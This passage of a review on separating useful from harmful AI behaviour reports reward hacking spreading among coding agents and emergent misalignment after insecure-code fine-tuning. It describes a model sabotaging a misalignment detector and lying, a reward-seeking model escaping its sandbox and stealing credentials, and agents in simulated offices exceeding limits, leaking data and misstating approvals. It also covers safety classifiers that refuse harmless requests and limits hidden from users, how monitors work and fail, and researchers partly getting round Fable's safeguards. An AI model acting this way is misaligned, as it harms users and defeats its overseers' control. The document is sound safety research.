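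Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid tested whether warnings and honest code reduce cheating, but not whether good practice spreads the way cheating does. Agents had little reason to copy honest code in these experiments, because it always failed the faulty test.

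*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation can spread. In the game, two teams of five agents each vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 6 and the other gains 6. The researchers trained one agent to argue for cooperation and placed it among four ordinary teammates, which raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% of rounds. When the trained agent could vote but not give reasons, the team cooperated in only 38% of rounds.

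Persuasion worked in both directions in teams of agents running on another model, Llama 3.1. One cooperative agent raised the cooperation rate from about 65% to 92%, while an agent trained to argue against cooperation cut it from 62% to 13%. Communication can therefore spread both useful and harmful behaviour, and cutting it off would stop both. These results come from simple games, so they do not show that careful programming would spread as easily.

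Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. They started with agents that had learned to cheat in training and let other agents read their code. Suppose each agent sees k earlier solutions. Let θ be the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the probability that it solves the problem honestly when none is. In their model, the share of cheats grows if

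k × θ ÷ u > 1

With five earlier solutions and an honest success rate of 60%, cheating spreads if θ is above 12%. More capable agents can slow the spread, because their genuine solutions make cheats a smaller share of the total. Agents that reviewed the code blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions.

The two studies differ on which models are most likely to copy cheats. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The model versions and types of cheating differed, so an assurer should not rely on a ranking from one test when choosing a model for another task.

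### Failures in simulated companies

Agents can also break a company's rules without copying anything or doing any favours. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured this in 1,158 runs of simulated office work, with ten models for each type of failure:

| Failure | Runs in which it occurred |
|---|---|
| Agents together paid a customer more than the shared limit | 47 of 60 (78.3%) |
| Agents disclosed restricted data to someone without permission | 70 of 90 (77.8%) |
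| A contract went to a reviewer without access to the relevant policy | 149 of 240 (62.1%) |
| An email misstated whether a discount had been approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 (25.3%) |
| Agents repeated a powerful manager's false claim that a supplier was to blame | 24 of 120 (20.0%) |

The overpayments resemble the drone swarm's excess transmissions because each agent could stay within its own limit while the total exceeded the shared limit. In the data-disclosure runs, one agent passed a request to a specialist agent with wider access. The specialist could have asked what the original requester was allowed to see, but did not in any of the 90 runs.

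Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose the failures and repair the workflows. One repair attached the original requester's permissions to every delegated request. In 20 new runs, this preserved delegation while blocking its harmful use: the agents still answered every request, and no restricted data reached an unauthorised person. Across all five types of failure, the original problem recurred in 3 of 100 runs after repair. This rate cannot be compared with the failure rate before repair, because the researchers chose the runs for diagnosis to include 44 failures. They retested each repair with only one model, and new audits reported 30 other possible problems.

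### What simulated workplaces leave uncertain

The failure rates in these experiments do not show how often such failures occur in real companies. In FavorBench, the reviewer is absent for ten tasks in a row, and half of those tasks are traps. Both agents run on the same model, whereas real projects may combine several. Absent teams never return to complain, and the software resets after every task, so damage cannot accumulate.

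Real agents may also have different incentives from those in FavorBench, which tells its agents to collect as many points as possible. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a company might tell a purchasing agent to "get a good deal" without attaching a score. Such an agent might have more or less reason to help others. The paper also notes that cooperation in earlier simulations varied even between runs of the same model, so a few runs may not be representative.

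Simulated people are another source of error, and Ma and colleagues used a language model to play the customer in the payment runs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, and objected less often when something went wrong. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), changing the simulated user can alter an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Real customers and colleagues might stop some of these failures by objecting, or cause others by putting more pressure on the agents. Developers would need trials with real people to find out which effect is larger.

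## Separating useful from harmful generalisation in a single general model

A single language model can cause harm that nobody asked for, even without other agents. The mechanism is generalisation, which also makes the model useful. A model that has learned to correct many programs can correct one it has never seen, so developers can release the same model for millions of different tasks. But bad behaviour learned in one setting can generalise to others in the same way, and some of the abilities a model learns, such as finding flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders. Developers can try to control how far a behaviour generalises, keep some knowledge out of the model, or restrict how people use it.

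### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues described the best-known case of a bad lesson spreading in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which appeared in Nature in January 2026 after a first version in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which means that they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, the assistant's answers contained code with security flaws. Nature Asia's summary of the article gives the main results:

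| Behaviour | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code | Rarely | Over 80% of the time |
| Gives misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions | 0% | About 20% |

Misaligned answers are those that conflict with the values the developers intended. For example, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical reflections, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The 20% figure applies to questions the researchers selected, so it does not show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

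*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control experiments that help to explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational, so flawed code alone is not enough. The difference may lie in what the examples imply about the assistant, since giving flawed code to someone who needs working code is harmful, while giving it to a student who wants to study security flaws is helpful.

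The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets it as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, but according to Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues think it is still unclear how the effect spreads between tasks.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Examples of insecure code fit the lessons "write insecure code" and "cause harm" equally well. Because the examples cover only code, they cannot show the model that the lesson applies only to code. What the model learns then depends on which lesson is easier to reach from its existing state.

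Models seem to learn a broad lesson more easily than a narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post, summarises a study that compared the two. Separate training runs converged on the same internal representation of general misalignment. The general solution fitted the training examples better than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances. The researchers had asked AI safety experts beforehand what would happen, and the experts failed to predict the result.

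A simplified calculation shows how training can favour the general solution. Suppose that fine-tuning can adjust only two numbers, both of which start at 0. The number g makes the model more harmful everywhere, and n affects only its code. Training has to raise the model's score for insecure code to 10, where

score = 3g + n

We assume the model already has a strong general concept of harmful behaviour, so g has three times the effect of n. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each number in proportion to its effect on the score. It therefore raises g three times as fast as n and stops at g = 3 and n = 1. The general part, g, contributes 9 of the 10 points and also changes the answers to unrelated questions.

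The narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 10, reaches the same score but requires a total change of 10, while the general solution requires only √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. Developers could steer training towards the narrow solution by adding examples of good behaviour on other subjects, or by penalising any change in the model's answers on those subjects. Both methods require them to specify where the trained behaviour should not apply.

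If different training runs converge on one representation of misalignment, developers could monitor or suppress it. They would have to check what else depends on it, since a model may also use it to write a convincing villain or recognise a fraudulent email.

### Cheating during training

A model can learn bad behaviour even if developers write no harmful examples. In reinforcement learning, it may discover reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. The hide-and-seek agents did this when they exploited errors in the simulated physics. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

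In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else such a model learns. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment. The researchers then tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when programming, so an assurer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

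In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale at Anthropic. They trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 sets of tasks they knew to be hackable, taken from the company's real training. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials, and attacked outside computers to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the hackable tasks caused the change.

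But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or offered no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seems to have learned to pursue a high score by almost any means, which is narrower than general malice but harder to detect. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary tests of behaviour would hardly reveal it. An assurer would need to include tests in which misbehaviour earns a higher score.

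Qi and colleagues consider it very difficult to remove every opportunity to cheat from the training tasks when the amount of reinforcement learning is large, and they expect this to become harder as models improve. Developers therefore also need ways to stop any cheating that goes unnoticed in training from generalising into other harmful behaviour.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the idea behind Betley and colleagues' educational examples. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "write insecure code", and they leave it out when people use the model. The instruction can then account for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Forbidding the behaviour may do the opposite. In Anthropic's 2025 study, telling the model not to hack made it more likely to sabotage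 and lie, perhaps because a model that hacked anyway was also learning to disobey.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, give a mathematical account of the method. In simplified form,

pressure to learn a trait = level that training rewards − level the model already shows with the prompt

Suppose the answers that training rewards contain working code 90% of the time and insecure code 90% of the time. The developers want the model to learn only the first trait:

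| Trait | Level without the prompt | Level with the prompt | Left to learn without the prompt | Left to learn with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | 50% | 50% | 40 points | 40 points |
| Insecure code | 5% | 85% | 85 points | 5 points |

The prompt removes nearly all the pressure to learn the bad trait and leaves the pressure to learn the good one unchanged. A prompt that also made the model write working code 90% of the time would prevent it from learning anything useful. Developers can measure how often a prompt elicits each trait before training, so they can test many prompts without training a model on each. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards.

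The method suppresses the behaviour but does not remove it. In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary conditions. But the misalignment returned easily when the system prompt resembled the training prompt, and to some degree when it only mentioned writing code. A company that deployed such a model as a programming assistant could therefore trigger the behaviour by accident.

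Inoculation also requires a prompt that produces the unwanted behaviour, and a model with good safety training may refuse to follow it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed because the model refused or the prompts were too weak, although the best of ten rewordings worked better. The paper proposes replacing the prompt with adapters, which are small add-ons to the model. Qi and colleagues recommend inoculation only alongside tests for hackable tasks and monitoring of training records.

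### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Controlling how a model generalises from its training does not help when what it learns has both good and bad uses. A biologist developing a vaccine and a terrorist seeking a weapon may need some of the same facts. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so attempts to remove a dangerous ability after training also make the model worse at legitimate science.

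Developers can instead remove the relevant text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, using fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for truly dangerous ones. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms, which covers about 92% of the training documents.
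2. A small classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the unwanted subject.

A stronger version of the filter skips the second stage and removes every document the first stage flags. In the last phase of training, it removed 9.36% of the documents, while the two-stage filter removed 4.96%. The second-stage classifier therefore kept almost half of the flagged documents, and running it took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

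O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models scored at about chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge and worse than the unfiltered model on another. They were not noticeably worse on subjects outside biology.

The filtered models were also more resistant to later training on the missing material, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain their parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the unwanted material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless material quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the unwanted knowledge after such training.

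Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues note that a company that controls access to its model could benefit from it by keeping the sensitive facts in a separate database and letting the model consult them only for trusted users.

### More precise ways to filter

Filtering training data should remove the most useful knowledge in subjects close to the one that developers target. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by removing medicine while trying to keep biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. If a biology article has one paragraph on treatment, token filtering removes only that paragraph. Among models that were equally poor at medicine, those trained with token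 filtering predicted biology texts better than those trained with document filtering.

The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical texts as well as a model with token filtering. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On the subjects Rathi and Radford wanted to keep, the token-filtered models showed no noticeable loss, while they scored around chance on two medical exams. These models also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model, although one might expect a model to need some medical knowledge to recognise such questions.

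Both kinds of filtering depend on correct labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates labelling mistakes better. During training, examples labelled as unwanted change only a designated set of parameters, which developers can later remove. Unlabelled examples of the same subject also mainly change those parameters, so removing them also removes much of the knowledge the labels missed. In a test on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did.

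In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also train the model to be worse at predicting medical texts while it learns from filtered data. At 1 billion parameters, teaching such a model medicine took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cautions that removing information does not by itself determine how quickly a model can learn it later.

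### Why removal did less to reduce hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot removed security material when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, K3, solved 33.3%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

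Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking ability grew with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

One explanation for the small effect is that hacking relies on general skills. Finding and exploiting a software flaw requires understanding code, predicting what a program will do and testing ideas, all of which a model also learns from ordinary programming. Developers cannot remove those skills without making the model worse at programming. A specific fact about a virus, by contrast, may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out.

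O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to produce abusive text. They think filtering training data can prevent a model from learning precise knowledge, but not from acquiring propensities, which do not depend on particular facts. When they tested models from another project, filtering out harmful text did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

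The Kimi result is weaker evidence for this explanation than it first appears, because the experiments differed in more than their subject:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed material | Dual-use biology | Medicine | Software security |
| When the filtering applied | From the start of training | From the start of training | Only in later stages |
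| Main test | Questions about facts | Exam questions and free answers | Working attacks on software |
| Information supplied in the test | None in the main tests | None | Source code, a hint and the finished program |

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the model could still use any security knowledge K3 had learned. The test also supplied much of the information the model needed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also did well when they were given the relevant text. Part of the difference may therefore come from whether a model had to recall information or use information it was given, rather than from whether the subject was biology or hacking.

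General programming skill also does not fully determine hacking skill. On one of Moonshot's own programming tests, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2, only slightly above K3's 55.95, yet its hacking score was more than double K3's despite the removal. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, but the uneven gains suggest that hacking depends partly on something more specific, which developers might be able to leave out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and US government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

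The explanation is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. A fair test would train a model without security material from the start and measure both hacking and ordinary programming, with and without information supplied in the prompt. Until then, developers of open-weight models should not assume that filtering will reduce a general skill as much as it reduces factual knowledge. At 81%, the released model is still good at attacking software. Moonshot defends the release by arguing that closed models available for at least three months are better at hacking, and that the same ability helps defenders.

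### Classifiers on requests and answers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can leave an ability in place and check each use of it, usually with a classifier that monitors the conversation and blocks requests or answers it flags as harmful. This resembles a shield but has no proof of soundness, because the classifier learns what counts as harmful from examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) evaluated an early version of its classifiers for Anthropic's Claude models. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, they resisted varied attempts to trick the model, including kinds of attack that were not in their training data.

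When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of mistaken refusals affects many people, as with false alarms from runtime monitors. Suppose users seek help with a weapon in 10 of a million conversations. Classifiers that block all 10, but also 0.38% of the others, will block about 3,800 harmless conversations, or 380 for each harmful one. This may be acceptable for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but not for minor harms.

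Computing costs are easier to reduce. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs. The one that Anthropic chose for real use begins with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model while it works. This costs little because the model has already calculated those numbers. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together. The average cost is

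cost of the first stage + share of exchanges passed on × cost of the second stage

If the first stage uses 1% as much compute as the model, the second uses 20%, and 5% of exchanges reach the second stage, the total is 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 2%. Running the second stage on every exchange would use 20%. Of the four designs, the chosen one used the least compute and was the most robust, measured by the number of serious weaknesses human testers found per thousand queries. Its refusal rate on real traffic was also acceptable.

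Engineers still have to decide what the classifiers should block. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of 430 software flaws, divides work on each flaw into three stages. Security analysis explains the flaw, a proof of concept triggers it, for example by crashing the program, and an exploit turns it into an attack. Defenders need the analysis and often the proof of concept, so a classifier that blocks everything about a flaw would stop them from fixing it. A boundary between the stages would preserve more useful work, but *CyberDualEval* notes that public sources use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, which would make training examples for a classifier unreliable.

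### Routing risky requests to a weaker model

A mistaken refusal does less harm if another model still answers the user. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also rerouted suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and users were notified each time.

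Suppose a classifier flags 4% of harmless requests. If the system refuses them, users lose 4% of the model's value. If a weaker model answers them instead, and its answers are worth 80% as much, users lose 4% × 0.2 = 0.8%. This smaller loss lets a company set its classifiers more cautiously. Routing flagged requests to a weaker model reduces harm only if that model cannot do much damage with them, and it does nothing about harmful requests that the classifier misses.

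Anthropic gave Fable's classifiers what it calls a safety margin by having them flag many requests that were probably harmless, because a request close to the boundary might be harmful. When testers did not try to evade the classifiers, Fable made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way past the safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such bypasses completely. Cryptographic arguments also imply limits on what any filter can guarantee.

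Anthropic soon widened the margin. Its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the incident had revealed no ability unique to Fable. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

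The 5% was an average, and the safeguard affected some users much more. At first, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so biologists gained little from Fable's greater abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revised classifier reduced these transfers by about 85% in August. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, such as interpreting laboratory results, and then retrained it. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but did not report how many it missed. If the new version missed no more than the old one, better classification made the safeguard more permissive without making it less safe.

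Users also need to know when a safeguard has changed an answer. Fable originally limited its help with some requests about developing advanced AI, and it did not tell users when it did so. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made these limits visible after strong criticism. Hidden limits are a particular problem for researchers, who may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best attempt and draw false conclusions.

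Some requests are hard to judge however well a model reads them, because the text is the same whether the purpose is good or bad. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A request to study such a toxin could come from a drug company or a poisoner. For this reason, Fable was still sending requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model in August, which made Fable unsuitable for professional drug development.

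In such cases, Anthropic decides partly based on who is asking. It launched the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend important software. A separate programme gives verified life scientists access to several models with looser biology safeguards. This allows useful work that a classifier would block, but safety then also depends on verifying users correctly and keeping others out of their accounts.

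## Whether the two can be separated in principle

Some requests look the same whether their purpose is good or bad. Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can ever fully separate useful behaviour from harmful behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects many of their arguments and concludes that general guarantees are impossible once a complex AI system operates in the open world, though it accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The arguments draw on statistics, computer science, cryptography, control engineering and philosophy, and they prove quite different things.

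### How much the observations differ

Every test for harmful behaviour relies on observations, such as the robots' positions or the words of a request. How well a test can work depends on how much the observations of harmful behaviour differ from those of useful behaviour. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance. If useful behaviour produces observations with probabilities P and harmful behaviour with probabilities Q, then

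TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(B) − Q(B)| for any set B of observations

The distance is 0 if the two kinds of behaviour look exactly alike and 1 if they never produce the same observation. Suppose a test blocks the behaviour whenever the observation falls in some set B. Its detection rate is then Q(B) and its false-alarm rate is P(B), so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this inequality to software that detects AI-written essays. The inequality holds for every test. At a distance of 0.3, a test that catches 90% of the harmful behaviour must also block at least 60% of the useful behaviour.

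In an invented example, a monitor counts the cloakroom robots near a fire exit to predict whether they are about to block it:

| Robots near the exit | Share of harmless episodes | Share of episodes that end in a blockage |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 50% | 20% |
| Two | 30% | 30% |
| Three or more | 20% | 50% |

For a table like this, the distance is half the sum of the differences, or ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. Stopping the robots when three or more are near the exit prevents 50% of the blockages and interrupts 20% of the harmless episodes. Stopping them when two or more are near it prevents 80% and interrupts 50%. To prevent 90%, the monitor would also have to stop them in half of the remaining cases, which raises the interruptions to 75%. This is above the minimum of 60%, but *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) shows that for some pairs of distributions a test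 can reach the limit exactly.

The inequality especially overstates the achievable detection rate when false alarms must be rare, as they must for most runtime monitors. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) examines tests of whether a person's data was used to train a model. With a distance of at most 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the inequality allows a detection rate of up to 10.1%, but the best possible test in the cases studied achieved 0.22% to 0.24%.

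The inequality has no term for the mechanism behind the behaviour. Two behaviours can come from the same rule and still look different, so a shared mechanism does not in itself prevent them from being separated. For example, an ant in a mill senses much the same scents as an ant on a raid, but an observer who can see the whole column can tell whether the ants are moving in a circle or along a trail.

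Engineers can often increase the distance by observing more. If the monitor in the example took 20 independent counts in each episode and stopped the robots whenever high counts outnumbered low ones, it would catch about 94% of the blockages and interrupt fewer than 4% of the harmless episodes. Real counts taken a second apart are not independent, so the monitor would need more of them or a different kind of evidence, such as the directions in which the robots are moving. Waiting for evidence helps only if the system can still prevent the harm afterwards.

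Engineers can also use a classifier to set a lower limit on the distance between two behaviours, but not an upper limit. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, note that the total variation (TV) distance determines the lowest possible error when the two behaviours are equally common. That error is (1 − TV) ÷ 2, or 35% at a distance of 0.3. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on such a balanced sample, the distance must therefore be at least 0.9. But as Garland points out, a classifier's failure proves nothing, because a better one might succeed. An assurer can thus show that two behaviours are separable, but cannot conclude from poor test results that they are inseparable.

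Useful behaviour is also varied, and one kind may resemble the harmful behaviour far more than the rest does. In one of Garland's examples, 10% of students write so much like an AI model that the distance between their writing and the model's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must then wrongly accuse at least 75% of these students, or 7.5% of all students. If no student may face a false-alarm rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of the AI-written essays. Garland chose these figures for illustration and does not know the true ones. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that rarely errs on average may still block one unusual but useful emergent behaviour almost every time.

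If useful and harmful behaviour produce identical observations when the safeguard has to act, the distance between them is 0 and the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate. Preventing all the harm then means preventing all the benefit. The same problem can arise in testing. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that behavioural tests cannot distinguish two models that behave alike in every tested case but differently elsewhere. The danger is greatest when a model can recognise that it is being tested. The paper presents its result as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. Monitoring during deployment will cover cases that the tests left out.

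### Undecidable questions

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. For instance, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it squares its input.

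No algorithm can determine, for every possible controller, whether it would ever cause a particular harm, such as driving a robot into a fire exit. Suppose a checker could do this. For any program T, someone could write a controller that first runs T and drives the robot into the exit only if T finishes. Checking this controller would therefore determine whether T finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program.

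Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, carried this argument over to the behaviour of physical groups. They studied the Ising lattice, a grid of simple magnets called spins, each in state 0 or 1 and influenced only by its neighbours. Physicists use such models for magnets, and also for neural activity and flocking. The magnetisation is the share of spins in state 1, a marker much like the share of robots standing still. The proof has four steps:

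1. Gu and colleagues design small blocks of spins whose lowest-energy state carries out a logical operation.
2. They tile the lattice with these blocks, so that each layer calculates the next step of a cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells that all change together according to a local rule.
3. Some cellular automata can run any computer program, so the lowest-energy state of the lattice can contain the whole history of any program.
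4. They add larger blocks whose spins are almost all 0 or almost all 1 depending on the program's progress. The magnetisation then depends on what the program does.

No algorithm can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice, because doing so would solve undecidable problems. Knowing all the local rules is therefore not always enough to work out how the whole behaves.

The proof applies to infinite lattices. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most scientists consider any finite system computable, but reply that physicists need the concept of infinite systems to understand real ones. That is a fair defence of the result as physics, but an assurer has to approve a finite swarm for a limited time. Finite problems can still be far too large to solve, as state explosion shows. Großmann lists several results of this kind, including a proof that checking even simple properties of a common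 type of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. These results concern the hardest cases, as Großmann also says, and many practical cases are easier.

An assurer can also manage without a correct answer for every possible system. A conservative checker returns "safe" when it has a proof and "not shown to be safe" otherwise. Rice's theorem implies that such a checker will reject some safe designs, but it need never approve an unsafe one. Designers can then choose designs that pass. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys a security policy. Before running the program, the customer's computer checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

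Some behaviour may be impossible to predict without following it step by step. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, calls this computational irreducibility and uses it to define emergence. One example is Langton's ant, which moves around a grid by two simple rules. It wanders seemingly at random for about 10,000 steps, then builds a straight track by repeating the same 104 steps. Irreducibility makes such a change hard to foresee, but a runtime monitor can still work because it follows the system step by step. A fallback controller also needs to predict only the few seconds it takes to reach a safe state.

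### Predictable patterns in unpredictable systems

Even if nobody can predict every detail, the details may not matter. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to replace every block of N cells with a single cell and every N steps with a single step. The simplification works if two calculations always agree:

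run the original for N steps, then simplify = simplify, then run a new rule for one step

Simplifications are known for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. One of these, rule 184, is a model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves to the right if the next cell is empty. The simplified version groups cells into pairs and tracks only whether each pair contains zero, one or two cars. It no longer shows where each car is, but it still shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams, so an engineer who wants to prevent jams would lose little by using it.

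Rule 110 is a harder case because it can run any computer program, so some questions about its future are undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless found a pattern of five cells that can be present at the start but that the rule can never produce. Its absence after the first step is therefore a provable safety property of an undecidable system. They call such predictable aspects trivial, which they are for understanding rule 110, but an assurer wants this kind of guarantee, provided that the harmful pattern is among the impossible ones.

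Israeli and Goldenfeld's most informative example is a 14-state cellular automaton that can imitate all other cellular automata. Its inventors, Albert and Culik, had left part of its rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having the cell keep its state, and the resulting automaton has a simplified four-state version that never changes. This version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. Their way of filling the gaps helped to make a system with undecidable behaviour predictable in some respects, which supports the case for designing systems so that they can be checked.

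These results do not guarantee that a useful simplification exists for a given swarm or AI model. Cellular automata are far simpler than either, and a simplification may discard the detail that makes a behaviour harmful. For example, a traffic model that shows only jams leaves out collisions between individual cars.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even an assurer who knows exactly which behaviour is harmful may be unable to enforce the distinction. Schneider considered monitors that watch a system step by step and can only halt it, and proved that they can enforce nothing but safety properties. The proof rests on three limits:

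- The monitor sees only the run in progress, so it must be possible to judge each run on its own.
- It cannot know what the system will do next, so it cannot allow a violation in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a program sends no messages after reading a private file, because it can halt the program just before it sends one. The monitor cannot ensure that a shop serves every customer who has paid, because even if it prevents the shop from doing anything else first, the shop may do nothing.

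Some requirements fail the first condition. Whether a program leaks a secret can depend on what it would have done if the secret had been different, which a single run does not show. Engineers can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as forbidding all messages after the program reads the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

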